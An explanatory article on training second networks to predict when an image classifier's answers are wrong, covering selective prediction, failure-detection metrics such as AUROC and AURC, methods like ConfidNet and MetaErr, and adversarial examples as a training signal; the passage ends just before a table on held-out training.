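# Training a second network to tell when a model's predictions can be trusted, and the use of adversarial supervision

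## What is a trust estimator, and how is it judged?

A trust estimator is a machine learning model that gives each of another model's answers a numerical score, which should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. Both models are usually neural networks, which are programs whose behavior comes from numerical weights fitted to examples during training. The score is needed because an ordinary classifier always returns an answer. For example, a network trained to tell apes from bears will label even a photograph of a house number as an ape or a bear.

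A clinic might use an image classifier to look for tumors in tissue samples. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested such a classifier, which was right on 94.0% of images that resembled its training data and 73.9% of images from clinical sites outside that data. Pathologists don't have time to check every image, but they could check the most doubtful tenth if a second network picked those images out. This second network is the trust estimator, and the classifier is the primary model, the already trained model whose answers need checking. The primary model is also called a base model, target network or mentee, and the trust estimator a meta-model, observer, confidence network or mentor.

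To use the score, engineers choose a threshold. If the score is above it, the system gives the primary model's answer; otherwise, the system abstains and sends the image to the pathologist. This is called selective prediction, or selective classification when the answers are classes.

The primary model already supplies a crude trust score. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its internal scores into non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the softmax confidence is the number for the class it predicts. If the classifier gives "healthy" 0.70 and "tumor" 0.30, its softmax confidence is 0.70 whatever the tissue contains. The true class probability (TCP) is the number assigned to the correct class, so it is only 0.30 if the tissue contains a tumor. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) argue in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* that softmax confidence runs high for right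 and wrong answers alike because it is always the largest number. TCP separates right answers from wrong ones much better, but computing it requires the correct label, which isn't available when the model is in use. They therefore train a second network, ConfidNet, to predict TCP.

Abstention is much older than deep learning. C. K. Chow worked on it for character recognition in 1957, and both Chow and Martin Hellman published on the "reject option" in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and a handover carries a penalty of *c*. If the model is right with probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the system should hand over whenever 1 − *p* exceeds *c*. With a handover penalty of 0.1, it should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

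*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for rejecting an input. Ambiguity rejection applies to inputs in a region of familiar data where the model cannot recover the right answer, perhaps because the classes overlap there or the model is too simple. Novelty rejection applies to inputs unlike anything in the training set. The survey also describes three designs. A separated rejector filters inputs before the predictor runs and shares no information with it, a dependent rejector uses the predictor's output or internal representation, and an integrated rejector is part of the same model as the predictor. Most trust estimators are dependent rejectors, so engineers can add one to a finished model, and it can catch ambiguous cases, which a filter that only compares inputs with the training set will mostly miss.

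### Predicting failures, calibrating probabilities, detecting strange inputs

Failure prediction means ranking or flagging individual answers by how likely they are to be wrong. Two neighboring tasks often pass for it.

An estimator's scores are calibrated if they match how often the classifier is right, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. Calibrated scores can still be useless for picking out errors. The classifier is right on 94% of familiar tissue images, so an estimator that gave every one of them a score of 0.94 would be calibrated, but it would give the pathologist no reason to check one image before another. Conversely, an estimator that gave every right answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51 would rank the answers perfectly, but its scores would be badly calibrated. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018)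 therefore treats ranking and calibration as separate problems and concentrates on ranking, because good methods for calibrating a finished ranking already exist.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that ranking is enough for any accept-or-abstain decision. A clinic's engineers can set the threshold on labeled images held back from training, using a rule such as "hand over 20% of cases" or "leave at most 5% errors among the rest", without reading the scores as probabilities. Their argument seems right for familiar data, but a threshold chosen this way relies on later images resembling the held-out ones. Calibration matters when a doctor reads the number itself, or when the system applies the cost rule above.

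Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs from outside the training distribution. Unlike failure prediction, it has a correct answer that does not depend on the primary model. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show how much the two tasks can differ. They brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from two to four. At a factor of two, the images already differ from the training data, but the classifier still gets four in five right, so an OOD detector that rejected them all would mostly discard correct predictions. The classifier also gets 6.3% of the original images wrong, and OOD detection is not designed to flag those errors because the images resemble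 the training data.

The same researchers then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew which collection each image came from. Across 27 OOD collections and two network designs, it missed many of the classifier's errors. Even when the OOD images belonged to entirely new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images, and it did worse on altered and attacked images. New classes are the only case where knowing that an image is OOD is enough to know that the prediction is wrong, because the classifier can't choose a class that isn't on its list of answers.

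Researchers also make the reverse mistake of treating a classifier's doubt as a sign that an input is unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cat-versus-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They used a standard method that measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. It barely beat chance at detecting the dogs, because the network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat. Many trust estimators also use the primary model's internal features. If those features are similar for a dog and a cat, a second network that relies on them has little information for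 detecting the dog.

The tasks can occur together in a safety-critical system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) considers a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. It distinguishes three monitors: one for the specified operating conditions, such as weather and lighting, one for OOD images, and one for inputs on which this particular network fails, which is the task of a trust estimator.

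### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Jaeger and colleagues, whose benchmark FD-Shifts compares trust scores across many such differences, use a classifier for apes and bears to illustrate the main kinds:

- Corruption shift degrades the image and leaves its subject alone, as when an ape appears in a blurred or noisy photograph.
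- Sub-class shift brings in an unfamiliar variety of a familiar class, such as a species of ape absent from the training photographs. They count changes of site or equipment here as well, so tissue images from a new hospital fall under this heading.
- New-class shift brings in something that is neither ape nor bear. A meerkat is a near case because it is still an animal in a similar setting. A house number is a far one.

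Under corruption and sub-class shift, the correct answer is still one of the classifier's classes, so a trust estimator has to separate right answers from wrong ones within the unfamiliar data. Under new-class shift, every answer is wrong, so the estimator only has to recognize that the data is unfamiliar. A method that does well on house numbers may therefore do poorly on tissue images from a new hospital, and a single figure for "OOD performance" can fail to show this difference.

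### Scoring the scores

Five predictions can illustrate the usual measures. Sorted from highest to lowest trust score, the primary model's answers might be right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Each step down in the threshold accepts one more prediction. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted.

| Rank by trust score | Primary model's answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
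|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose five answers, ranked from most to least trusted, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. They form six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer ranks higher in every pair except the one formed by the third and fourth answers, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

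FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the targets. If errors are the targets, catching 95% of two errors means catching both, so the system has to flag everything from third place down. That also flags one of the three right answers, for an FPR95 of 1/3. Some papers treat right answers as the targets instead. Keeping all three then means accepting one of the two errors, so the same ranking has an FPR95 of 1/2. Readers therefore need to know which convention a paper uses to interpret its FPR95.

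AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the selective risk over all thresholds. In the version that Geifman and colleagues defined, it is the mean of the last column: (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5, or about 0.20. Lower is better. The best possible ordering, with both errors ranked last, would score 0.13, and the difference of about 0.07 is the "excess AURC". Their realistic example is a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Its error rate was about 29% when it answered everything and about 6% when it answered only the half with the highest softmax confidence. With a perfect ranking, it would have made no errors until coverage passed 71%.

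Implementations of AURC differ. Jaeger and colleagues' published version joins the points of the curve with straight lines and would give about 0.16 on the five predictions. The difference shrinks as the test set grows, but it is safest to compare AURC values only within one paper.

AUROC does not account for how often the primary model is right, so a training method could raise it by making the primary model worse, if the added errors were easy to spot. This cannot happen when the primary model is frozen, because every trust estimator is then tested on the same errors. AURC depends on the primary model's accuracy as well as the trust score's ranking, which makes it useful for comparing whole systems. However, it is easy to mistake an improvement in AURC that comes from a better classifier for one that comes from a better trust score.

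AURC also gives the most weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Such an error stays in the accepted set at almost every threshold, and at high thresholds few other predictions are accepted with it. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the weight of an error as −ln(1 − G), where G can be read as the share of predictions with a lower trust score. This weight climbs steeply as G approaches one. For example, two rankings of the same five answers, from most to least trusted, can both have an AUROC of 0.5 but differ in AURC. The first (wrong, right, right, right, wrong) has an AURC of 0.50, and the second (right, wrong, right, wrong, right) has an AURC of 0.35.

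Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as a defect. In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-10, AURC preferred the method with the lower accuracy and the poorer ranking because its rival had made a few very confident errors. The images behind those errors were mostly ambiguous or carried the wrong label. Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones, and for simple right-or-wrong scoring it reduces to a formula:

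AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

The original five predictions score 1/6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4² = 0.12, and the two orderings just compared both score 0.20. When Traub and colleagues rescored 13 methods with AUGRC, the top three changed on five of six datasets, so we should give little weight to small differences in AURC between published methods. It is less clear whether punishing confident errors heavily is wrong in itself, because those are the errors that affect a clinic that accepts only the most trusted tenth of answers.

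Even the softmax baseline is easy to measure badly. A very confident classifier produces many values so close to one that the computer rounds them to exactly one, losing their order. In one test by Jaeger and colleagues, computing the softmax with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers cut the baseline's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. A new trust estimator could look like a clear improvement over the 32-bit baseline even if it were no better than the 64-bit one.

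### How much of the primary model is visible

Methods need different levels of access to the primary model, which limits who can use them. An outsider who sees only the predicted label can train a second network on a record of right and wrong answers, but cannot compute softmax confidence or TCP. With access to scores, the outsider also sees the probability for each class. Internal features, the numbers computed by the network's middle layers, usually carry more information than the final scores. Gradients measure how a small change in each input number or weight would change the result, and computing them normally requires the model itself.

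Black-box access means seeing only a model's outputs, either labels alone or labels with scores, but usage varies in the wider literature. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts sampling probabilities as grey-box access, along with internal activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also separates access to log-probabilities from black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool-call records, but not the model's internals. A "black-box" trust estimator may therefore still need scores that a commercial service does not return. The same care applies to attacks, which the 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, classifies partly by the attacker's knowledge.

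### Adversarial examples, discriminators and adversarial supervision

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

The loss measures how badly the model does on an input, and it is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Its gradient gives how fast the loss changes as each number in the input increases. The method uses only the sign of the gradient, and moves every number by the same small step ε in the direction that increases the loss.

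Suppose a toy tumor detector takes two measurements, computes z = 20x₁ − 10x₂, and converts z into a probability of tumor, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a real tumor with measurements (0.4, 0.6), z is 2 and the probability is 0.88, so the detector is right. The gradient of the loss with respect to the measurements is about (−2.4, +1.2). An attack with ε = 0.1 shifts each measurement by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, giving (0.3, 0.7). This lowers z to −1 and the probability of tumor to 0.27, so the detector now answers "healthy" with a confidence of 0.73. The direction of the shift matters more than its size here, since raising both measurements by 0.1 would have increased the probability of tumor to 0.95.

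For a linear model like this one, the recipe gives the most damaging change possible within the step size. For deep networks it is only an approximation, but it is still effective because small changes to an image's thousands of values add up. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained the same kind of network on both clean and attacked images, its error rate on attacked images fell to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Softmax confidence is therefore a poor guide on attacked images, even for a network trained to resist them.

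A discriminator is a network that learns to tell two sources of data apart, such as images from an old hospital and images from a new one. It outputs the probability that an item came from the first source. Usually a second network trains against it, adjusting its own outputs to make the two sources indistinguishable to the discriminator. If the second network succeeds, the discriminator can do no better than output one half for every item. Ian Goodfellow and others popularized this setup in 2014 as a way to generate realistic images, with real and generated pictures as the two sources.

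Adversarial supervision is any training signal for a trust estimator that comes from attacked inputs or from an opposing network. It takes three forms. Engineers can attack the primary model and train the estimator on the attacked inputs. This supplies failures with known labels, because a slightly altered image of a tumor still shows a tumor. They can also train an opposing network to challenge the primary model's predictions or the confidence placed in them. Or they can use a discriminator to compare domains. Corbière and colleagues do this to train their second network to produce confidence maps that look alike on labeled images from one setting and unlabeled images from another.

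These forms also have different requirements. A domain discriminator needs images from the new setting, but not their labels. The fast gradient sign method needs gradients, but not always those of the model under attack, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that their original digit classifier misclassified 40.9% of the adversarial examples generated against their hardened one. An engineer with only black-box access to a primary model can therefore attack a substitute and test which of the altered inputs also fool the primary model.

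## How is a second network trained to predict the first one's errors?

Training a trust estimator requires a finished primary model and a set of inputs with known labels. There are four steps:

1. Freeze the primary model, so that its weights and answers no longer change.
2. Run it on the labeled inputs and record each answer, along with the output scores or internal features if they are available.
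3. Compare each answer with the label and convert the outcome into a target, the number that the estimator should output for that input.
4. Train the estimator to predict the targets, changing only its own weights.

For example, a clinic might have 10,000 labeled tissue images, of which its classifier gets 9,400 right. The simplest training target for the estimator is 1 for each of those 9,400 images and 0 for the other 600. After training, the estimator can score new, unlabeled images.

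Engineers have to choose the target, the estimator's input and the loss, and published methods differ on all three. Corbière and colleagues train ConfidNet to predict the true class probability (TCP) from the primary model's internal features. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) gives its estimator only the image. Risk Advisor, from *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021), also uses only the primary model's input, but with decision trees instead of a neural network. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) presents RED, which learns a correction to softmax confidence.

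| Method | What the estimator uses | Target | Type of estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | Internal features | TCP | Neural network, squared-error loss |
| MetaErr | Raw input | Right or wrong | Neural network, cross-entropy loss |
| Risk Advisor | Raw input | Right or wrong | Ensemble of decision trees |
| RED | Input and softmax confidence | Target score minus softmax confidence | Gaussian process |

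An estimator that starts from the raw input works with any primary model, but it has to learn to recognize tumors or cats from scratch. An estimator that uses the primary model's internal features can skip that work, but it misses whatever those features fail to capture. An estimator that receives only the input can still learn which answers are wrong, because a frozen model normally gives the same answer to the same input every time.

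### Why predict the true class probability?

If the second network's target is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error, narrow misses and gross errors get the same target. For a tissue sample that contains a tumor, a classifier that gives "tumor" a probability of 0.48 is wrong, as is one that gives it 0.01, and the target is 0 in both cases. Using the true class probability (TCP) instead gives targets of 0.48 and 0.01. TCP also distinguishes a correct answer at 0.55 from one at 0.99, so the thousands of images that the classifier gets right provide graded targets too.

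Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed this target in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, along with two guarantees for a classifier with K classes. If TCP is above 1/2, the answer is right. If TCP is below 1/K, the answer is wrong. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, gives the full proof, which is short:

- Suppose TCP is above 1/2. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can match the correct class, and the classifier picks the correct one.
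- Suppose TCP is below 1/K and the answer is right anyway. Then the correct class has the highest probability, so all K probabilities are below 1/K and add up to less than one. Probabilities have to add up to exactly one, so the answer must be wrong.

When TCP is between 1/K and 1/2, the prediction can be right or wrong. Suppose two images in a three-class problem both belong to the first class. The classifier gives the three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for the first image, and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 for the second. It classifies the first image correctly, with a TCP of 0.40, and the second incorrectly, with a TCP of 0.45. Ranking by TCP would put the wrong prediction above the right one, even when the true labels are known.

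The bounds meet at 1/2 when there are two classes, but with 100 classes the gap between them runs from 0.01 to 0.50. Corbière and colleagues nevertheless found very little overlap between right and wrong answers on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because modern networks are overconfident and give nearly all the probability to one class, so the correct class's probability rarely falls in the middle of the range.

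Dividing TCP by softmax confidence removes the overlap. The ratio is 1 for a right answer and less than 1 for a wrong one, so the two images above score 0.40/0.40 = 1 and 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. However, every right answer now has the same target, which Corbière and colleagues expected to be harder to learn.

These guarantees apply to the real TCP, not to an estimate of it, so a ConfidNet score of 0.6 does not prove that an answer is right. An estimator that does not see the label minimizes squared error by outputting the average TCP of the inputs it cannot tell apart. A higher average does not always mean a higher chance of being right.

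Even the best possible estimator of true class probability (TCP) can rank predictions in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier gives one group of images probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for two classes, and gives another group 0.55 for one class and 0.15 for each of three others. If these probabilities match how often each class is correct, the classifier is right on 52% of the first group and 55% of the second. But the average TCP is 0.52² + 0.48² = 0.50 in the first group and 0.55² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.37 in the second, so the estimator would give the first group higher confidence scores. An estimator trained on right/wrong targets with enough data would rank the two groups correctly. The case for TCP is therefore the practical one that its graded targets are easier to learn from when errors are few.

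### How ConfidNet learns it

An image classifier has an encoder, which turns the image into internal features, and final layers that turn the features into class probabilities. ConfidNet is a small stack of five fully connected layers that takes the features from near the end of the encoder and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Its loss is the average of

(predicted TCP − actual TCP)²

over the labeled images. If the actual TCP is 0.30 and ConfidNet outputs 0.70, that image contributes 0.4² = 0.16.

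Training has two phases. In the first, the encoder stays frozen and only ConfidNet's own layers learn. Corbière ran this phase for 100 passes through the training data and kept the version that best detected errors on held-out images. In the second phase, he copied the encoder and trained the copy together with ConfidNet's layers. The copy can learn features more useful for spotting errors without changing the classifier's answers, because the classifier still uses the original encoder.

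The second phase must change the copy only slightly, because the copy starts from features that already work. Corbière trained for only a few passes through the data and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He also turned off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout left on, the second phase brought no improvement. The extra encoder roughly doubles the computation for each image.

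### How much better is it than softmax confidence?

Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with softmax confidence and two other trust scores, MC Dropout and Trust Score.

MC Dropout leaves dropout on while the classifier makes predictions. The researchers ran each image through the classifier 100 times, with different parts disabled each time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of this average, which is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly over the classes.

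Trust Score, which Heinrich Jiang and colleagues published in 2018, compares a new input with the training data. It divides the input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class, using only the densely populated part of each class. Suppose an image is 2 units from the tumor images and 6 from the healthy ones. If the classifier predicts "tumor", the score is 3, and if it predicts "healthy", the score is 1/3. Distances become less informative when each input consists of many numbers. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2022), in *Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning*, say this begins at about 1,000 numbers, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

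The main measure in the comparison was AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the targets. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that the system flags. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall, so higher is better, and a random ranking scores about the same as the error rate. The results for a standard network on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

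| Trust score | AUPR (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | AURC (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.4 | 91.2 | 49.2 | 12.7 |
| MC Dropout | 48.1 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 13.3 |
| Trust Score | 41.8 | 87.9 | 54.4 | 18.0 |
| ConfidNet | 53.7 | 92.1 | 45.1 | 11.8 |

ConfidNet beats softmax confidence by 5.3 points in AUPR, well outside the variation between runs, which was less than one point for both methods. Its lead in AUROC is under one point. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions, ConfidNet lowers the share of errors that are also accepted (FPR95) from 49% to 45%, which is a real improvement but still nearly half.

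The gain varies a lot between datasets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ConfidNet raised AUPR from 47.3 to 59.7 for a network with a single hidden layer. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, it raised AUPR only from 46.2 to 48.6.

On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the best AUPR (73.6, against 71.3 for softmax confidence), but MC Dropout had the best AURC (101.4, against 108.5 for ConfidNet). Most of MC Dropout's lead in AURC came from averaging many runs, which made the classifier more accurate. The part of AURC that depends only on accuracy, found by subtracting excess AURC from AURC, was 55.0 for MC Dropout and 61.3 for ConfidNet, while the two methods' excess AURC was nearly the same.

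The benefit of the second training phase varied by dataset. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet's AUPR after the first phase alone was 71.3, no better than softmax confidence, so the whole gain came from fine-tuning the copied encoder. On MNIST, the first phase raised AUPR for a small convolutional network from 36.1 to 44.5, and the second added less than a point.

Corbière and colleagues illustrate ConfidNet's advantage over MC Dropout's entropy with two house-number images, one that the classifier got wrong and one that it got right. The entropy was about 0.79 for both, while ConfidNet scored the wrong answer 0.45 and the right one 0.89. They explain that entropy ignores which class gets which probability, so it is the same for a right answer with probabilities of 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01 as for a wrong answer with the first two swapped. Softmax confidence has the same weakness, since it would be 0.65 in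 both cases. On the two actual images, however, softmax confidence also scored the right answer higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.60 for the wrong one.

### Which loss works best?

The estimator can also be trained with binary cross-entropy on right/wrong targets instead of squared error on TCP. This loss treats the estimator's output as the probability that the model's answer is right, and equals the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. For a wrong answer, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, while an output of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Corbière and colleagues also tried focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that puts more weight on hard examples, and a ranking loss that penalizes the estimator when a wrong answer scores above a right one.

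These are the AUPR figures from their 2019 experiments, which is why the scores for ConfidNet and softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 differ from those in the previous table:

| Training signal | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on TCP | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| Binary cross-entropy on right/wrong | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Focal loss on right/wrong | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| Ranking loss | 48.1 | 44.0 |
| Softmax confidence (no second network) | 48.2 | 45.4 |

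The ranking loss did worst, scoring slightly below softmax confidence on both datasets. This is surprising because AUPR measures ranking. Corbière and colleagues think TCP helps because it gives finer information about each answer, which matters most when the classifier makes few mistakes.

The comparison only partly supports that explanation, because it changes the target and the loss together. Training with squared error on right/wrong targets would separate the two effects, but the published results do not include it. The margins are also small. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment for their later paper, the score for softmax confidence rose by three points, more than the two-point gap between TCP and cross-entropy in the table. The order of the top three losses is therefore uncertain.

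Corbière and colleagues changed only the target, dividing TCP by softmax confidence, and found that AUPR fell from 49.9 to 48.8 on CIFAR-10 but rose from 50.5 to 51.4 on CamVid, a set of street scenes. On CamVid, the classifier labels every pixel, so a single image supplies more than 170,000 predictions to learn from. This fits the idea that a target with stronger guarantees helps when errors are plentiful. Yet cross-entropy on right/wrong targets reached only 49.0 on CamVid, below plain TCP, so plentiful errors were not enough to make the simplest target competitive. Neighboring pixels tend to be misclassified together, so there are far fewer distinct mistakes than the pixel count suggests.

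### Learning from right and wrong answers alone

In MetaErr, Totakura and Chakraborty run the primary model on a "probe set" of labeled images kept out of its training data and mark each answer right or wrong. They then train a second image network with binary cross-entropy to predict those marks from the images. The method needs only black-box access to the primary model, so even a hospital that rents its classifier and sees only the diagnoses could use it. Once trained, the second network needs only the new image, so it can run first and save the computation of running a large primary model on inputs it would probably get wrong.

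The same method extends to other tasks, with a different training target for each. When the primary model estimates a person's age from a photograph, the target is the size of its error in years. When it outlines objects in an image, the target is the overlap between its outline and the correct one.

Totakura and Chakraborty report the primary model's accuracy at different "declaration rates", which is another name for coverage. Here are their CIFAR-10 results, with a last column for the highest accuracy that any ranking could reach:

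| Declaration rate | Softmax confidence (%) | MetaErr (%) | Average of the two scores (%) | Highest possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.80 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 60% | 99.30 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 70% | 90.87 | 91.51 | 92.54 | 91.54 |
| 80% | 78.76 | 80.07 | 81.10 | 80.10 |
| 90% | 70.19 | 71.17 | 72.19 | 71.20 |
| 100% | 64.08 | 64.08 | 64.08 | 64.08 |

MetaErr beats softmax confidence at every rate from 50% to 90%, by at most 1.4 points. At the lowest rates, softmax confidence matches or slightly beats MetaErr. Going by this table, an engineer who can see the scores would gain little from the second network.

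Some of the figures are also impossible. The primary model was right on 64.08% of the test images, or 6,408 out of every 10,000. If it answers only 7,000 of them, at most 6,408 of those answers can be right, which is 91.54%. MetaErr comes within 0.03 points of this limit when the model answers 70%, 80% or 90% of the images, so its ranking would have to be almost perfect. That would be remarkable for a network that trained for only five passes and whose only input was the images. The average of the two scores exceeds the limit at all three rates, and some of the competing methods exceed their limits in the CIFAR-100 and SVHN results.

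The softmax figures also look too good. This CIFAR-10 classifier supposedly got only 0.2% wrong among the most confident half of its predictions, while Geifman and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, which was more accurate overall, got about 6% wrong. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but together with the impossible values, it is a good reason not to use the table to judge how large MetaErr's advantage is.

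Totakura and Chakraborty also deliberately made their primary models weak, to test MetaErr on models that often fail. Accuracy was 64.1% on CIFAR-10, 23.2% on CIFAR-100 and 19.6% on SVHN, where random guessing among the ten digits would give about 10%. A weak model gives the second network plenty of errors to learn from. The clinic's classifier makes only 600 errors in 10,000 images, and the experiments did not test a primary model with so few errors.

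A separate experiment gives some indirect support. Totakura and Chakraborty trained a network on CIFAR-10 with only 10% of the training images labeled. The network then labeled the rest, and they used MetaErr to pick the labels most likely to be right for further training. This reached 47.4% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the best of five other methods. With 1% of the images labeled, MetaErr and the best alternative both reached 17.0%.

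### Risk Advisor and RED

Lahoti and colleagues tested the right/wrong approach on a wider range of primary models, including random forests and logistic regression as well as neural networks. Their method, Risk Advisor, uses ten models to estimate the probability that the primary model is wrong, then averages their estimates. Each of the ten is a sequence of decision trees in which later trees correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The ten differ in their random starting points and in the samples of data they learn from.

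The spread of the ten estimates can also indicate why a prediction is uncertain. If all ten put the chance of an error at 50%, the case looks like a toss-up, perhaps because the classes overlap. If five are 0% and five are 100%, the average is still 50%, but the spread suggests that the models were trained on too little similar data. More training data could help in the second case but probably not in the first. In a simple demonstration, Lahoti and colleagues had a primary model try to separate two concentric circles of points with a straight line, which is impossible. Risk Advisor learned where the primary model made errors without any information about what type of model it was.

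The final risk score adds the average error probability to its entropy. The score starts to fall once the error probability passes two thirds, so an answer that is almost certainly wrong can rank below a doubtful one. For example, an answer with a 50% chance of being wrong scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while one with a 95% chance scores 0.95 + 0.29 = 1.24 because its entropy is lower. This should matter little for an accurate primary model, which rarely makes errors that are so easy to predict. The entropy also depends only on the average, so disagreement between the ten models does not affect the risk score unless engineers give the sources of uncertainty different weights.

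For image networks, Risk Advisor improved little on softmax confidence. AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.90 to 0.92 on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and stayed at 0.98 on MNIST. Trust Score did worse on all three, with only 0.64 on CIFAR-10. Gains were larger for some other kinds of model. On census records, AUROC for a random forest's errors rose from 0.75 with the forest's own uncertainty score to 0.87 with Risk Advisor, but for a small neural network on the same records it stayed at 0.80. The benefit of a second model therefore seems to depend heavily on how good the primary model's own score already is.

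RED adjusts the softmax confidence instead of replacing it. It trains a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions by comparing new inputs with known examples, to predict the difference between a target score and the softmax confidence. If the target is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, then at a softmax confidence of 0.90 the difference is +0.10 for a right answer and −0.90 for a wrong one. RED adds the predicted difference to the softmax confidence, so a predicted difference of −0.25 for a new image with a confidence of 0.90 gives a corrected trust score of 0.65.

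A Gaussian process also supplies a variance, which indicates how uncertain the correction is. For an input unlike any of the known examples, a typical Gaussian process predicts its default correction, usually zero, with a larger variance. The trust score then stays close to the original softmax confidence, and the engineer can see from the large variance that the estimator had little evidence for changing it.

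## Why are ordinary mistakes often not enough to learn from?

A trust estimator learns from the primary model's mistakes, and a good primary model doesn't make many. A classifier that is right on 99% of its 50,000 training images leaves only 500 errors to learn from, against 49,500 right answers, and one that is right on all of them leaves none.

The few errors a classifier makes on its training images also differ from the ones it makes later. Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier got 4.4% of its training images wrong, compared with 34.0% of held-out images. Training removes most mistakes on the training images, including ordinary confusions such as taking an otter for a beaver. A large share of the remaining errors are probably on images that are hard to fit, such as those with the wrong label. An estimator trained only on these errors has few examples of the ordinary confusions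 that are common on new images.

When errors are this rare, the estimator can also reach a low loss without learning to detect them. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, an estimator that outputs 0.99 for every image has an average cross-entropy of 0.056, compared with 0.69 for one that outputs 0.5 for every image.

Luo, Wong and colleagues ran into this problem in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (2021), using ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main classifier was right on 83.9% of 50,000 validation images. For the estimator, they gave a copy of the same network a new final layer and fine-tuned it on the training images. With cross-entropy on right/wrong targets, the estimator accepted all but about two of the classifier's 8,050 validation errors, and its AUROC was 51.6%, barely better than chance. Squared error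 on TCP, the loss behind ConfidNet, gave an AUROC of 60.1%.

### Training on held-out images

One remedy is to train the estimator on labeled images that the primary model has never seen. The errors are then typical of new data, but there may be even fewer of them. Corbière and colleagues tried this with ConfidNet, holding out 10% of the images. The table gives AUPR with errors as the targets, in percent:

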